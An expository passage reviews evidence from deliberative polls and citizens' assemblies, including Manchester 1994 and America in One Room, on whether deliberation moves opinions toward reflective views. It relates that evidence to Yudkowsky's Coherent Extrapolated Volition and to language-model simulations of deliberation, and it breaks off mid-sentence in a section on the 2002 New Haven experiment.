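# Does deliberation move opinions toward reflective views? Evidence from deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and language-model simulations

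## Deliberative polls as a test of what people would think on reflection

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public on a policy question. They then give the same people balanced information and a weekend to study and discuss the issue, and survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. The first poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from around Britain met to discuss crime. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 polls so far, in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

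Many of these polls had a practical purpose, such as advising a government or an electricity company. They also bear on an older philosophical question about whether people's views would move in a stable and knowable direction if they knew more and thought for longer. The answer matters to some artificial intelligence researchers, who have proposed building systems that act on what people would want after reflection. Researchers cannot observe a whole public after years of careful thought, but they can survey a few hundred people after a weekend of deliberation, which is a modest substitute.

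### How a poll runs

Fishkin started from a weakness of ordinary polls, which often record answers that people make up on the spot. In *Considered Opinions*, their report on the Manchester poll, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe a finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. When interviewers asked the same people the same question two years apart, the answers looked as if a small group held fixed views and a much larger group replied at random.

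A deliberative poll starts with random selection, which gives every citizen an equal chance of a place and lets researchers calculate a margin of error. In Manchester the organisers drew forty parliamentary constituencies, then one polling district in each, then individual names from the electoral register. Interviewers surveyed 869 people, a response rate of 74 percent. The first survey had 49 items on crime policy, most of them on five-point scales, and a short test of factual knowledge. The interviewers invited people to the weekend only after this survey, so the first answers record what people thought before they had any reason to prepare. The invitation came with a hotel stay, £50 and a chance to appear on television, and about a third of the 869 attended.

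In the weeks before the event, participants receive a briefing booklet that sets out the main arguments for and against each proposal. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, explain that an advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically vets the booklet for balance and accuracy. They count these weeks as part of the experiment, since participants start following news on the topic and discussing it with family and colleagues. Much of that talk is one-sided, because people mostly talk with others like themselves.

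During the weekend of a deliberative poll, organisers assign participants at random to small groups so that most groups contain a range of views. A trained moderator draws out quiet members, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group hears every major argument in the briefing booklet. Each group also writes questions for panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another, and the panels answer in front of the whole sample. In Manchester, participants spent five and a half hours in groups of ten to twenty and five hours questioning panels, first of experts and then of members of parliament from the three main parties. They then filled in the original questionnaire again.

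The groups reach no verdict. According to Fishkin and Luskin, they have to agree only on which questions to put to the panels. Participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, which may reduce the pressure to conform.

A citizens' assembly also consists of randomly selected people, but they meet over weeks or months and end with recommendations, usually by vote. The Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario each convened one. (Any randomly selected group that meets to deliberate is called a mini-public.) Because members have to produce the recommendations jointly, the result mixes what each of them thinks with what they could agree to propose. A deliberative poll measures individual opinion more cleanly, but gives participants far less time to think.

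### Fishkin's claim

Deliberative polls aim to show "what the public would think about an issue under good conditions" (Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues, 2022, *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*). This requires an inference about millions of people who did not take part. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, calls the inference hypothetical and sees it as both the merit and the vulnerability of the method. It holds only if the participants resemble the public in attitudes as well as demographics, and if the conditions can credibly be considered good.

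At least one government has based a major decision on this inference. In 2017 South Korea let nearly 500 citizens decide, through a deliberative poll, whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. After several days of deliberation, the participants favoured resuming construction by 59.5 to 40.5 percent, and the government went ahead.

Fishkin and Luskin also see the method as replacing thought experiments in political philosophy, such as John Rawls's, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The philosopher has to stipulate how the choice is presented to these imaginary people, and small differences in the presentation can change what they choose. Fishkin and Luskin would rather create the conditions for deliberation and observe what real people come to think. Their conditions are procedural: discussion should be informed,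 balanced, civil, focused on the merits of the arguments, and open to every view that a significant part of the public holds, but no one's reasoning has to meet a standard of quality.

The claim is hard to test because Fishkin does not treat opinion change as a criterion of success, although he concedes that there would be little reason to run such an elaborate event if change were rare. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* quotes an earlier book in which he argued that the conclusions of a well-run poll are the public's considered judgements "regardless of change". That is reasonable, since a view that survives good counterarguments has some support. But it means that the claim is consistent with opinions either shifting or staying the same, so the evidence for it has to be something other than the size of the shift.

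### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a far more ambitious version of the same counterfactual to the question of what a superintelligent AI system should aim at. Yudkowsky did not trust any programmer, himself included, to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the system work out what humanity would want under better conditions and start from that.

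Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under four conditions. The person would know more, as Fred would after looking inside the boxes. He would think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better. He would be more the person he wishes he were, so a man who disapproves of his own hatred would no longer act on it. And he would have "grown up farther together" with everyone else, because people form their views with other people. Asked what this meant in practice, Yudkowsky described an ideal that the system would approximate, which was to give a mind new knowledge, have it think for a year, and look at its opinions after fifty years of growing up.

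The word "coherent" in the title refers to agreement. One person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or self-contradictory, which he calls muddle, and different people's wishes may conflict. A proposal has coherence when many people's extrapolated wishes clearly support it without strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one of 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky revised parts of the scheme before finishing the essay, but it still depended on agreement. He thought it might be enough to predict, with 99 percent confidence, that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on a proposition. With too much spread, nobody could say what humanity wanted, and the scheme would fail.

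Language models have renewed interest in the question because they seem to offer a cheap way to work out what people would think on reflection. Researchers can instruct a model to answer as hundreds of different citizens and let them argue, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed drawing values for AI systems from simulated deliberation. Only comparison with real deliberation can show whether simulated citizens change their minds as people do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents built from the records of survey respondents reproduced neither the starting opinions of the Shin-Kori panel nor its later changes.

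### Net and gross change

Researchers can measure movement between two surveys in two ways. Net change is the shift in the group's average opinion, or in its share of support. Gross change is the amount of movement by individuals, whatever its direction. If *b* is a participant's answer before the event, *a* the same person's answer after it, and *n* the number of participants, then

net change = sum of (*a* − *b*) ÷ *n*

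gross change = sum of |*a* − *b*| ÷ *n*

where the vertical bars mean that a move down counts as much as a move up.

Suppose ten people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Three start at 2, four at 3 and three at 4, so the average is 3. During the weekend the three opponents move to 4, the three supporters move to 2, and the other four don't move. Six of the ten people have changed sides, and gross change is 1.2 points per person. The average is still 3 and the proposal still has three supporters, so the two surveys have identical overall results.

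Han, Fishkin and Luskin argue in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that net change matters more for democracy, because without it poll and election results stay the same. Gross change also matters when the question is what people would think on reflection, since six people in the example came away with a different idea of what they want. A net figure gives only the minimum number of people who changed their answer. In eight Texas polls on electricity that Fishkin describes, the share of people willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. At least 32 in every 100 people must have changed their answer, but the number could have been as high as 64, with 48 moving toward renewables and 16 moving away.

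Gross change can more easily happen by chance, because people who answer at random, as Converse suspected many do, will change their answers a great deal between two surveys without deliberating.

### Four questions for the evidence

To judge whether deliberative polls show what people would think on reflection, we need to know whether opinions change more than they would have without the poll, whether another group would have changed in the same way, whether the change lasts, and whether the new views are more reflective or just different.

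News that breaks between two surveys may change everyone's opinions, whether or not they deliberate. Researchers can account for this with a control group of comparable people who answer the same questions but do not deliberate, as in the 2019 American poll America in One Room. Luskin and colleagues call the basic design a quasi-experiment because it has no randomly assigned control group. They describe a substitute used in several polls, in which a separate random sample answers by telephone at about the time participants complete their final questionnaire. This is enough to check net change, but to check gross change the control group has to answer twice, so that researchers know how much individual answers change without deliberation. Neither approach removes self-selection, because participants chose to come and most of the people interviewers first approached did not.

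A random sample protects against an unrepresentative starting point, but it does not guarantee a representative discussion. One small group may hear a story that another doesn't, or an expert on one side may present the case badly. If a second sample given the same booklet reached different conclusions, the poll would have found only one of several views the public might reach on reflection. This is roughly Yudkowsky's spread, in a group instead of a single mind. If opinions consistently move in one direction, there is a different worry. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (2010) considers whether reflective opinions lean toward a particular political viewpoint, moral value or cultural orientation. If they do, it matters whether the lean results from good reasons or from the organisers' choices.

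The final survey takes place at the end of the event, when the arguments are fresh and the participants have spent two days together. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin suggests that citizens' surroundings may hold them back more than their capacities do, because they face manipulative messages, have little incentive to learn, and talk mostly with like-minded people. Participants return to those surroundings after the event. If their opinions then drift back, they may have forgotten what they learned, or they may only have gone along with the mood of the weekend. A follow-up survey that measures opinion but not knowledge cannot separate these explanations, which have very different implications.

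A change in opinion could come from a slanted booklet or social pressure even if it lasts and recurs in other groups. Because Fishkin and Luskin define good deliberation by its procedure, a poll can meet their criteria without any participant having reasoned well. Evidence of reflection has to come from the opinions themselves, such as whether people's policy views fit their values better afterwards. Philosophers also dispute whether even a person's ideally informed preference has authority over their actual one. Some AI researchers already assume that deliberative polls move opinions toward reflective views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the polls as a normative benchmark for language models' influence on their users' views, which makes sense only if the opinion shifts in those polls are worth imitating.

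### How far a weekend can stand in for reflection

A deliberative poll partly meets the first of Yudkowsky's four conditions and, to a small extent, the last. Participants end up knowing more about one topic, and they have done a little growing up together by talking with strangers who see things differently. They have not become more intelligent, and nothing in the procedure is designed to bring them closer to the people they wish they were. The Manchester weekend had ten and a half hours of discussion and questions, far less than a year of thought and fifty years of growth. Agreement after a weekend is therefore weak evidence of where views would settle after decades, and a disagreement between two groups at the end of the weekend might disappear with more time.

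The booklet also limits the test because it covers proposals and arguments already prominent among politicians and experts. Yudkowsky hoped to capture moral change as large as that between Americans in 1800 and Americans today. A carefully balanced briefing on slavery in 1800 would have given a share of its space to the slaveholders' arguments.

Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person whose wish it is. At long distance, the person finds the wish incomprehensible. A deliberative poll has an advantage here because participants report their new views themselves and can be asked about them. It gives no such assurance about the rest of the public, who have heard none of the arguments. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life nobody should claim to act on a friend's volition once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

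Each poll also shows only one way the deliberation could have gone. The organisers choose one booklet and one set of panels, assign participants to groups at random, and cannot rerun the weekend with the same people, who have already heard the arguments. Yudkowsky's imagined system would work through different possible outcomes, measure how much they differed, and leave options open where they did not converge. Pollsters can come closest to this by repeating the poll with new samples and comparing the results.

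## Before-and-after polls with control groups

When a deliberative poll has a control group, researchers can subtract the change among people who stayed at home from the change among those who took part:

estimated effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The second bracket, the change among the controls, stands in for how much the participants' opinions would have changed without the event. The two groups don't need to start with the same opinions, since a constant difference between them cancels out. But the estimate is right only if the participants would otherwise have changed as much as the controls did.

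In America in One Room, the American poll of 2019, people rated a proposal to reduce the number of refugees who may resettle in the United States, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average rating among Republican participants fell from 7.05 to 4.72, a change of −2.33. The estimated effect is this change minus the change among Republicans in the control group. The control group showed very little change on the policy questions, so the estimate is not far from −2.3. If news about refugees had lowered the ratings of Republicans in the control group by 2.33 as well, the estimate would have been zero.

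For people's feelings about the other party, the paper prints all four averages. Each person gave the party a "thermometer" rating out of 100, with higher numbers for warmer feelings. Democratic participants rated Republicans at 19.49 before the event and 32.56 after it, while Democrats in the control group went from 21.75 to 21.06. The estimate is therefore

(32.56 − 19.49) − (21.06 − 21.75) = 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76

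The same calculation for Republicans' feelings about Democrats gives 14.89.

### America in One Room

The event took place in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. The survey organisation NORC recruited registered voters for the event and the control group from its national panel. Of the 526 people who came, 523 completed the event and the final questionnaire. The control group had 844 members. Over the weekend, participants discussed immigration, the economy and taxes, health care, the environment, and foreign policy. They spent 90 minutes on each issue in small groups of about 13 and another 90 minutes in a session with experts.

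The questionnaire listed 47 proposals that presidential candidates or other policy makers were promoting at the time. Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on the 26 that divided the parties most. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15 percent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as the party's extreme group.

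The researchers report that the two parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and they count 19 of those shifts as significant. The printed tables seem to show 23, since the gap widened only for the Green New Deal, expanding oil and gas production, and taxing capital gains like wages. The 19 include rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. The gap on that proposal did not shrink significantly, but Republicans moved from opposing it to supporting it, joining the Democrats. When the researchers subtract the changes in the control group, the count is 20.

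Average support on some of these proposals, from 0 to 10, before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21 to 15 percent | 5.8 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 1.6 | 3.3 → 1.9 |
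| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Republicans moved most on immigration. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying fell from 79 to 40 percent, and the share who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. Their support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 percent. Democrats moved most on the savings bonds, a central proposal in one Democratic candidate's campaign. Their support for the bonds fell from 62 to 21 percent, and their support for the $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 percent. They had become worried about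 the cost of some proposals, given the national debt, and about setting a single wage for places with very different conditions.

The parties can move closer together without both moving toward the middle. On refugees, both parties became more opposed to cuts, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. On the savings bonds, both parties moved the other way. In 21 of the 26 cases, only one party's average moved toward the middle. These results fit better with the idea that particular arguments persuaded people in both parties than with the idea that deliberation makes everyone compromise.

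Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 proposals. For example, Republicans who had given 10 to cutting refugee numbers averaged 6.49 afterwards. Some of this movement would happen without deliberation, because people at the end of a scale can only move inward, and those who answered a little carelessly will tend to give a less extreme answer the second time. The same is true of the control group's extreme members. After subtracting their movement, Fishkin and colleagues still find a significant narrowing on all 26 proposals, so careless answers cannot be the whole explanation.

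The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply. The weekend's reputation for reducing polarization therefore comes from the proposals that were most polarized at the start, where people had the most room to converge and had perhaps heard the least from the other side.

Feelings about the other party followed a similar pattern. The more often people had given extreme answers on the polarized proposals, the more their feelings warmed. Among the ten Republicans with the most extreme answers, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29 out of 100. However, this group was small, and its ratings started so low that they had little room to fall.

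### The 1994 British crime poll

The Manchester poll on crime had no control group, so it gives only the first bracket of the estimate, the change in participants' opinions. But it records in detail what participants learned and tests whether that learning was related to their changes of opinion.

Luskin and colleagues compared answers before and after the weekend on 52 items: 49 policy questions and three debatable factual claims, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer changed significantly on 35 of them, or 67 percent. Chance alone would produce two or three such changes, but the items overlap, so the 35 changes are not independent evidence.

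Participants became less keen on prison. Answers to twelve of the sixteen questions about punishment changed significantly, all toward less severity. Kirby reported at the time in *The Independent*, which helped run the poll, that the share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime had fallen from 57 to 38 percent. Participants also became more protective of suspects' rights, including the right to remain silent under police questioning. They put less faith in policing and neighbourhood watch schemes, and more in parents and schools.

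These shifts were mostly modest on five-point scales. Average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, one of the larger shifts. Luskin and colleagues argue that an average shift of a full point would be nearly impossible, because someone in the middle of the scale can move only two points, many people already hold the view they would hold with more information, and moves in opposite directions cancel out. After deliberating, large majorities of participants still wanted the death penalty for some crimes and a tougher life for prisoners.

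Many participants can change their answers even when the average barely moves. On the death penalty question, the average went from 3.80 to 3.79, but 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time. On ending the presumption of innocence, the average was just as stable, and 55 percent changed their answers. Without a control group, we can't tell how many would have done so without deliberating, so these changes aren't enough to show that people thought hard and reached different conclusions.

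Participants learned a good deal about the legal system. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. Across four questions on the legal system, the share of correct answers rose from 53 to 71 percent. Knowledge of politics in general, such as the number of members of parliament, did not increase over the weekend.

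To find out whether learning drove the changes of opinion, Luskin and colleagues combined the policy questions into five indices, each running from 0 to 1. They then estimated an equation for each index:

change in opinion = *a* + *b* × *I* + *c* × *D*

Here *I* is the share of seven knowledge questions that a participant answered correctly after the weekend. *D* is how far the participant's first opinion was from the average of the rest of their small group. Including it allows for the group's influence. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the values that best fit the data.

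For the index of support for stricter punishment, *a* is −0.013 and *b* is −0.075. For a participant who started at the group's average (*D* = 0), the equation predicts that support falls by only 0.013 with no correct answers and by 0.088 with all seven correct. The average fall in the whole sample was 0.059. So the better-informed participants moved in the same direction as the sample and accounted for most of its movement. The same pattern held for police powers, suspects' rights and self-protection, but not for the role of families and schools, where knowledge made no difference.

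The equation measures learning by what people knew at the end, so someone who arrived knowing all seven answers would count as having learned the most. Luskin and colleagues chose this measure deliberately. A person who starts with six right answers can gain only one more on the test, however much they learn that the test doesn't cover, and research in psychology suggests that people who already know a lot tend to learn more. It is therefore reasonable to guess that people who knew more at the end had also learned more, but the result shows only that their opinions had moved further. They may have been better at following the experts, or more inclined to take the experts' side, whether or not they learned much.

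Education did not predict how much people's opinions changed on any of the five indices, and gender, age, class and race mostly did not either. Of 55 links between personal characteristics and changes in opinion, four were statistically significant, and chance would produce about three. This counts against the idea that the poll simply swayed a particular kind of person.

### How often averages move

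Most deliberative polls report some change in average opinion. Involve cites a tally by Fishkin in which 72 percent of 58 policy indices from nine national polls showed change, close to the 67 percent of items in the Manchester poll. A synopsis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, in which one of Fishkin's collaborators describes dozens of polls, claims that average opinion changes in almost every case. That is consistent with the lower figures, because a poll with fifty questions counts as showing change even if opinion moves on only a few of them.

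In an independent meta-analysis of 100 quantitative studies published between 1980 and 2020, Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs (2024) found that taking part in a mini-public changes people's policy attitudes, improves their knowledge and reasoning skills, and raises their internal efficacy, which is their sense of being competent to take part in politics. They also looked at other forms of participation, such as referendums, but found too few studies of these to draw firm conclusions.

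Roughly a quarter to a third of averages do not move, then, at least on the measures that organisers choose to report. If deliberation loosened opinions in general, or if participants went along with whatever they heard last, we would expect movement nearly everywhere. The death penalty in Britain and the estate tax in the United States, where neither party's average changed significantly, suggest that some opinions can persist through a weekend of counterarguments.

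Two later American polls repeated the 2019 design online, but they add less evidence than their size suggests. The first, in 2021, brought more than 900 people together to discuss climate and energy. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that opinions converged much as they had in 2019, but its only figure is that 70 percent of participants were willing to use less electricity. It does not give the figure from before the discussion, so readers cannot tell how much opinion changed. The second, in 2023, brought together 582 registered voters to discuss democratic reform. Its published results are more useful for judging whether opinions last.

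### Opinions after three months and after ten

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the democratic-reform poll with NORC and the non-profit Helena, surveyed participants and controls again about three months after the event. Its summary, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, gives percentages for all participants at each stage:

| Proposal | Before | Just after | Three months later |
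|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| Check vote counts with audits of random ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
| Keep electing one representative per district | 46 | 40 | 39 |

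After three months, about half of the 15-point gain on felony convictions remained, as did 10 of the 23 points on party challenges. The smaller shifts on audits and electoral officers lasted in full. Every policy change in the summary was still significant when compared with the control group.

The summary covers only changes that lasted, so it doesn't show how many other opinions moved during the weekend and then moved back. The figures show that deliberation can change policy views for months, but they probably overstate how much of a typical shift survives.

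The 2019 participants faced a harder test because they went home to a presidential campaign. Organisers surveyed them and the controls again in July 2020, ten months later. Fishkin and his co-researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants had moved to the left on four of the five issues and to the right on the economy. By July, much of this movement had reversed.

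Participants' scores in July 2020 still differed significantly from their scores before the event, so a study without controls would have reported a lasting effect. But once the researchers subtracted the control group's change over the same ten months, the difference seemed to disappear. Warmer feelings toward the other party had also faded. In PolicyEd's short video about the experiment, *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the researchers say that participants had mostly returned to their earlier policy views and feelings.

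The two follow-ups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. One came after three months and the other after ten. Voting rules may be less familiar than immigration or health care, so people have fewer habits of thought to return to. The 2020 campaign also exposed participants daily to one-sided arguments about the issues they had discussed.

Fishkin argues that the reversal does not undermine the purpose of a deliberative poll, because a government that consults the public wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade. That defence works for consultation, but less well for the claim that people's views move in a stable direction as they learn and think more, because the 2019 participants did not keep the views they held at the end of the weekend. Those views may still have been the better-informed ones, but views that depend on the arguments being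 fresh fall short of settled convictions.

There is less evidence on whether the changes lasted for the Manchester poll. Luskin and colleagues interviewed participants a third time about ten months later, but mention only one result. General political knowledge, which had not risen over the weekend, had risen significantly by then. They left the other findings for a later paper, so the article does not show whether participants still wanted fewer people in prison.

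### Lasting effects on engagement and votes

The delayed rise in political knowledge also appeared in America. Just after the Dallas weekend, participants had not improved at saying which party controlled the House of Representatives and the Senate. Ten months later they had improved, and they outscored the control group. Participants had not deliberated about either fact, so they must have learned them on their own. They were also following the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think that they had political opinions "worth listening to". The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the share of participants who thought this in the democratic-reform poll rose from 65 to 75 percent over the event and was still 74 percent three months later.

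Fishkin calls this a civic awakening, and it seems to have raised turnout a little. In October 2020, 91 percent of participants and 86 percent of controls said they would vote. The researchers believe that people with middling policy scores (3 to 5) were the most open to such an effect. In that group, participants were 6.4 percentage points more likely than controls to say they would vote, but the standard error was 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A statistical analysis of the steps between deliberation and voting provides better evidence. Deliberation made people follow the campaign more and know more, and those who did were more likely to vote. This held when the researchers used official voting records instead of people's own reports. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured, such as a growing interest in politics for other reasons, caused both the attention and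 the voting.

In the most surprising result, on voting intention, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Deliberation can't be credited with the whole 24-point difference, because the comparison uses only answers from October 2020. It doesn't adjust for the two groups' answers before deliberation, so any political difference between them at the start would remain in the result. The participants whose feelings about the parties are reported in the 2021 paper included 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans, so some Biden lead is unsurprising. Fishkin shows that the differences in make-up between the groups stayed stable across the surveys, which rules out uneven dropout but not a political difference that existed from the start.

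He and his co-researchers tried to account for starting points by modeling how the control group voted, using people's characteristics in 2019, including their party, policy score and opinions of Biden and Trump. The model's predictions were about right for most participants, which suggests that most voted roughly as they would have without the event. But it underestimated support for Biden among those with policy scores between 3 and 5, especially above 4. The researchers estimated that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the chance of a Biden vote by about 2 percentage points in the whole sample and 6 in the middle group. Those are large effects for one weekend a year earlier, but a small part of the 24 points.

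Among participants, policy scores predicted votes more strongly than they did among controls, and the scores from July 2020 predicted them best. Participants seem to have become better at choosing the candidate who matched their views at the time, which may explain how votes could change even though policy views had mostly reverted. If so, the weekend had a more lasting effect on how participants connected their opinions to their votes than on the opinions themselves.

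### Who accepts the invitation

A control group accounts for the effect of outside events, but it does less to account for differences between people who agree to deliberate and those who don't. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be more curious or more open to persuasion than the average citizen. Subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change removes differences in where the two groups started, but not differences in how readily they respond to arguments, because only the participants heard the arguments.

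The organisers reply that participants look much like everyone else. In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues compared the 301 people who attended with those who were interviewed but stayed away. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of 102 items, and most of the differences were small. The larger ones were on knowledge questions, some of which participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Before the 2019 event, participants and controls gave almost identical answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. Fishkin treats these answers as a rough measure of willingness to engage with opponents.

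This answers the cruder worry that only zealots or only moderates turn up, but it doesn't show whether those who stayed at home would have changed their views as much. In Manchester, about 35 percent of the people interviewed attended, and belief in prison as an effective deterrent fell by 19 points among them. If the other 65 percent would have moved just as far, deliberation would lower that belief by 19 points across the whole public. If they would not have moved at all, the fall would be about 7 points. Those who stayed at home might even have moved the other way.

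A better design would choose participants by lottery from people who had already agreed to come, and use those not chosen as controls. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* comes close by using the random selection of members for a citizens' assembly in Lisbon. Two full-day sessions raised members' political knowledge, their sense that politicians respond to people like them, and the importance they gave to the issues discussed. These results support the findings on engagement but don't test whether policy views move. Even a perfect lottery would give an accurate estimate only for the kind of person who volunteers. *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy* (2024) found that an assembly in Poland benefited dissatisfied and radical members as much as others, but warned that recruitment tends to attract people who are already politically engaged.

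### Answers meant to please

Participants in a deliberative poll get a free trip, attention from politicians and several days of friendly treatment from committed organisers, and they may want to give something back. If they sense that the organisers hope to see open minds and less hostility between parties, they can adjust their answers to the final questionnaire accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Comparison with a control group doesn't reveal it, because people in the control group haven't been hosted and so don't have the same reason to please the organisers.

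The procedure offers some protection against participants answering to please the organisers. Participants answer in confidence, nobody asks them for a show of hands, and moderators are trained to hide their own views. In 2019 more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The pattern of results is also hard to explain as politeness, because participants would have had to guess that the organisers wanted less severe treatment of refugees, a lower minimum wage and no government bonds for babies. In Manchester they would have had to guess that the organisers favoured shorter sentences but had no opinion on hanging.

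Changes in feelings toward the other party are harder to interpret. Participants in America in One Room reported warmer feelings just before leaving, after three days with the same small group, and it was fairly obvious which answer would count as a success. The warmth had largely gone ten months later. The later surveys don't show whether some of it had been courtesy or whether it was real and a bitter campaign destroyed it, since either would explain the decline.

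This objection applies least to results that participants could not produce simply by wanting to please the researchers. Goodwill does not help someone correctly name the party that controls the Senate, and participants had to actually vote to appear as voters in the official records. Both kinds of evidence concern engagement. For changes in policy views, the best defence is still that they varied in ways that are hard to explain by goodwill.

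### The choice of booklet and experts

Organisers decide which proposals to discuss, which facts to put in the briefing materials and which experts to invite. A control group can show that the event as a whole changed opinions, but not whether different, equally fair choices would have changed them in the same way.

To limit their own influence, the organisers of America in One Room had subject experts with opposing views and a non-partisan advisory committee check the materials. Small groups could also send questions to neutral fact checkers during the event. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a slanted booklet could not do much by itself, because in polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. But the booklet also set the agenda for the discussions, and moderators worked through its arguments one by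 one.

The Manchester poll shows how the choice of facts in briefing materials could sway participants even without deliberate bias. A newspaper drafted the materials, and there is no reason to doubt their accuracy. The two facts that participants learned best were that Britain had more prisoners than any other country in Western Europe, and more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined. Both are reasons to wonder whether prison works, and participants became more sceptical of prison. If they had instead learned two equally true facts about crimes committed by people on early release, they would have scored just as well on a knowledge test but might have ended up wanting longer sentences.

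Balance between two sides does not fully solve this, since someone still has to choose the strongest considerations on each side. Fishkin and colleagues say they made every effort to balance the materials and panels in 2019, and opinions on immigration still shifted markedly toward sympathy for refugees and undocumented immigrants. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences became part of the discussion. The survey results fit two readings: these experiences gave people a missing perspective they needed to think properly, or they were moving stories that outweighed less vivid drawbacks. Anyone who uses the shifts in these polls as a standard for judging other influences on opinion, as *DeliberationBench* does for language models, relies on the organisers' choices as well as the participants' reasoning.

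## Experiments that separate information, private thought and discussion

A control group can show that a deliberative event changed opinions, but not which part of the event changed them. Most of the change could come from reading, private thought, conversations at home, the experts or the small-group discussions.

A substitute for deliberation has to include whichever part of deliberation changes opinions. If reading alone changes them, a simulation needs no conversation, but if conversation changes them, the simulation has to reproduce the exchange, including who hears which argument and from whom. Researchers can test whether conversation matters for language models by using a sealed monologue, in which an agent sees only its own earlier turns. The cause also affects how to interpret the change. Group pressure can't explain a shift that happens while someone reads alone, but a person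 whose view shifts in conversation may have heard a good argument or felt outnumbered.

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) summarises a disagreement among political theorists about how much talk matters. Robert Goodin holds that talk is useful mainly because it starts people thinking, and that they could get the same benefit by imagining other people's points of view. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore hold that people reason best when they argue with someone who disagrees, because they must either answer the challenge or revise their position.

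### Preparation at home and the event itself

In March 2002, 133 people from the New Haven area of Connecticut attended a deliberative poll on whether the regional airport should expand and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into the weekend by randomly assigning participants to sixteen small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone returned to both topics on Sunday.

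Participants answered the same questions before the event, after the Saturday morning session and at the end. By the second questionnaire, everyone had received the same booklet and had the same chance to read it and talk about it at home, but only half had discussed any given topic on site. If the sessions change opinions, those who had just discussed a topic should have moved further on it than those who had not.

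On tax sharing, participants rated four options: leaving each town in control of its own revenue, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. With each rating scored from 0 to 1, the main index was

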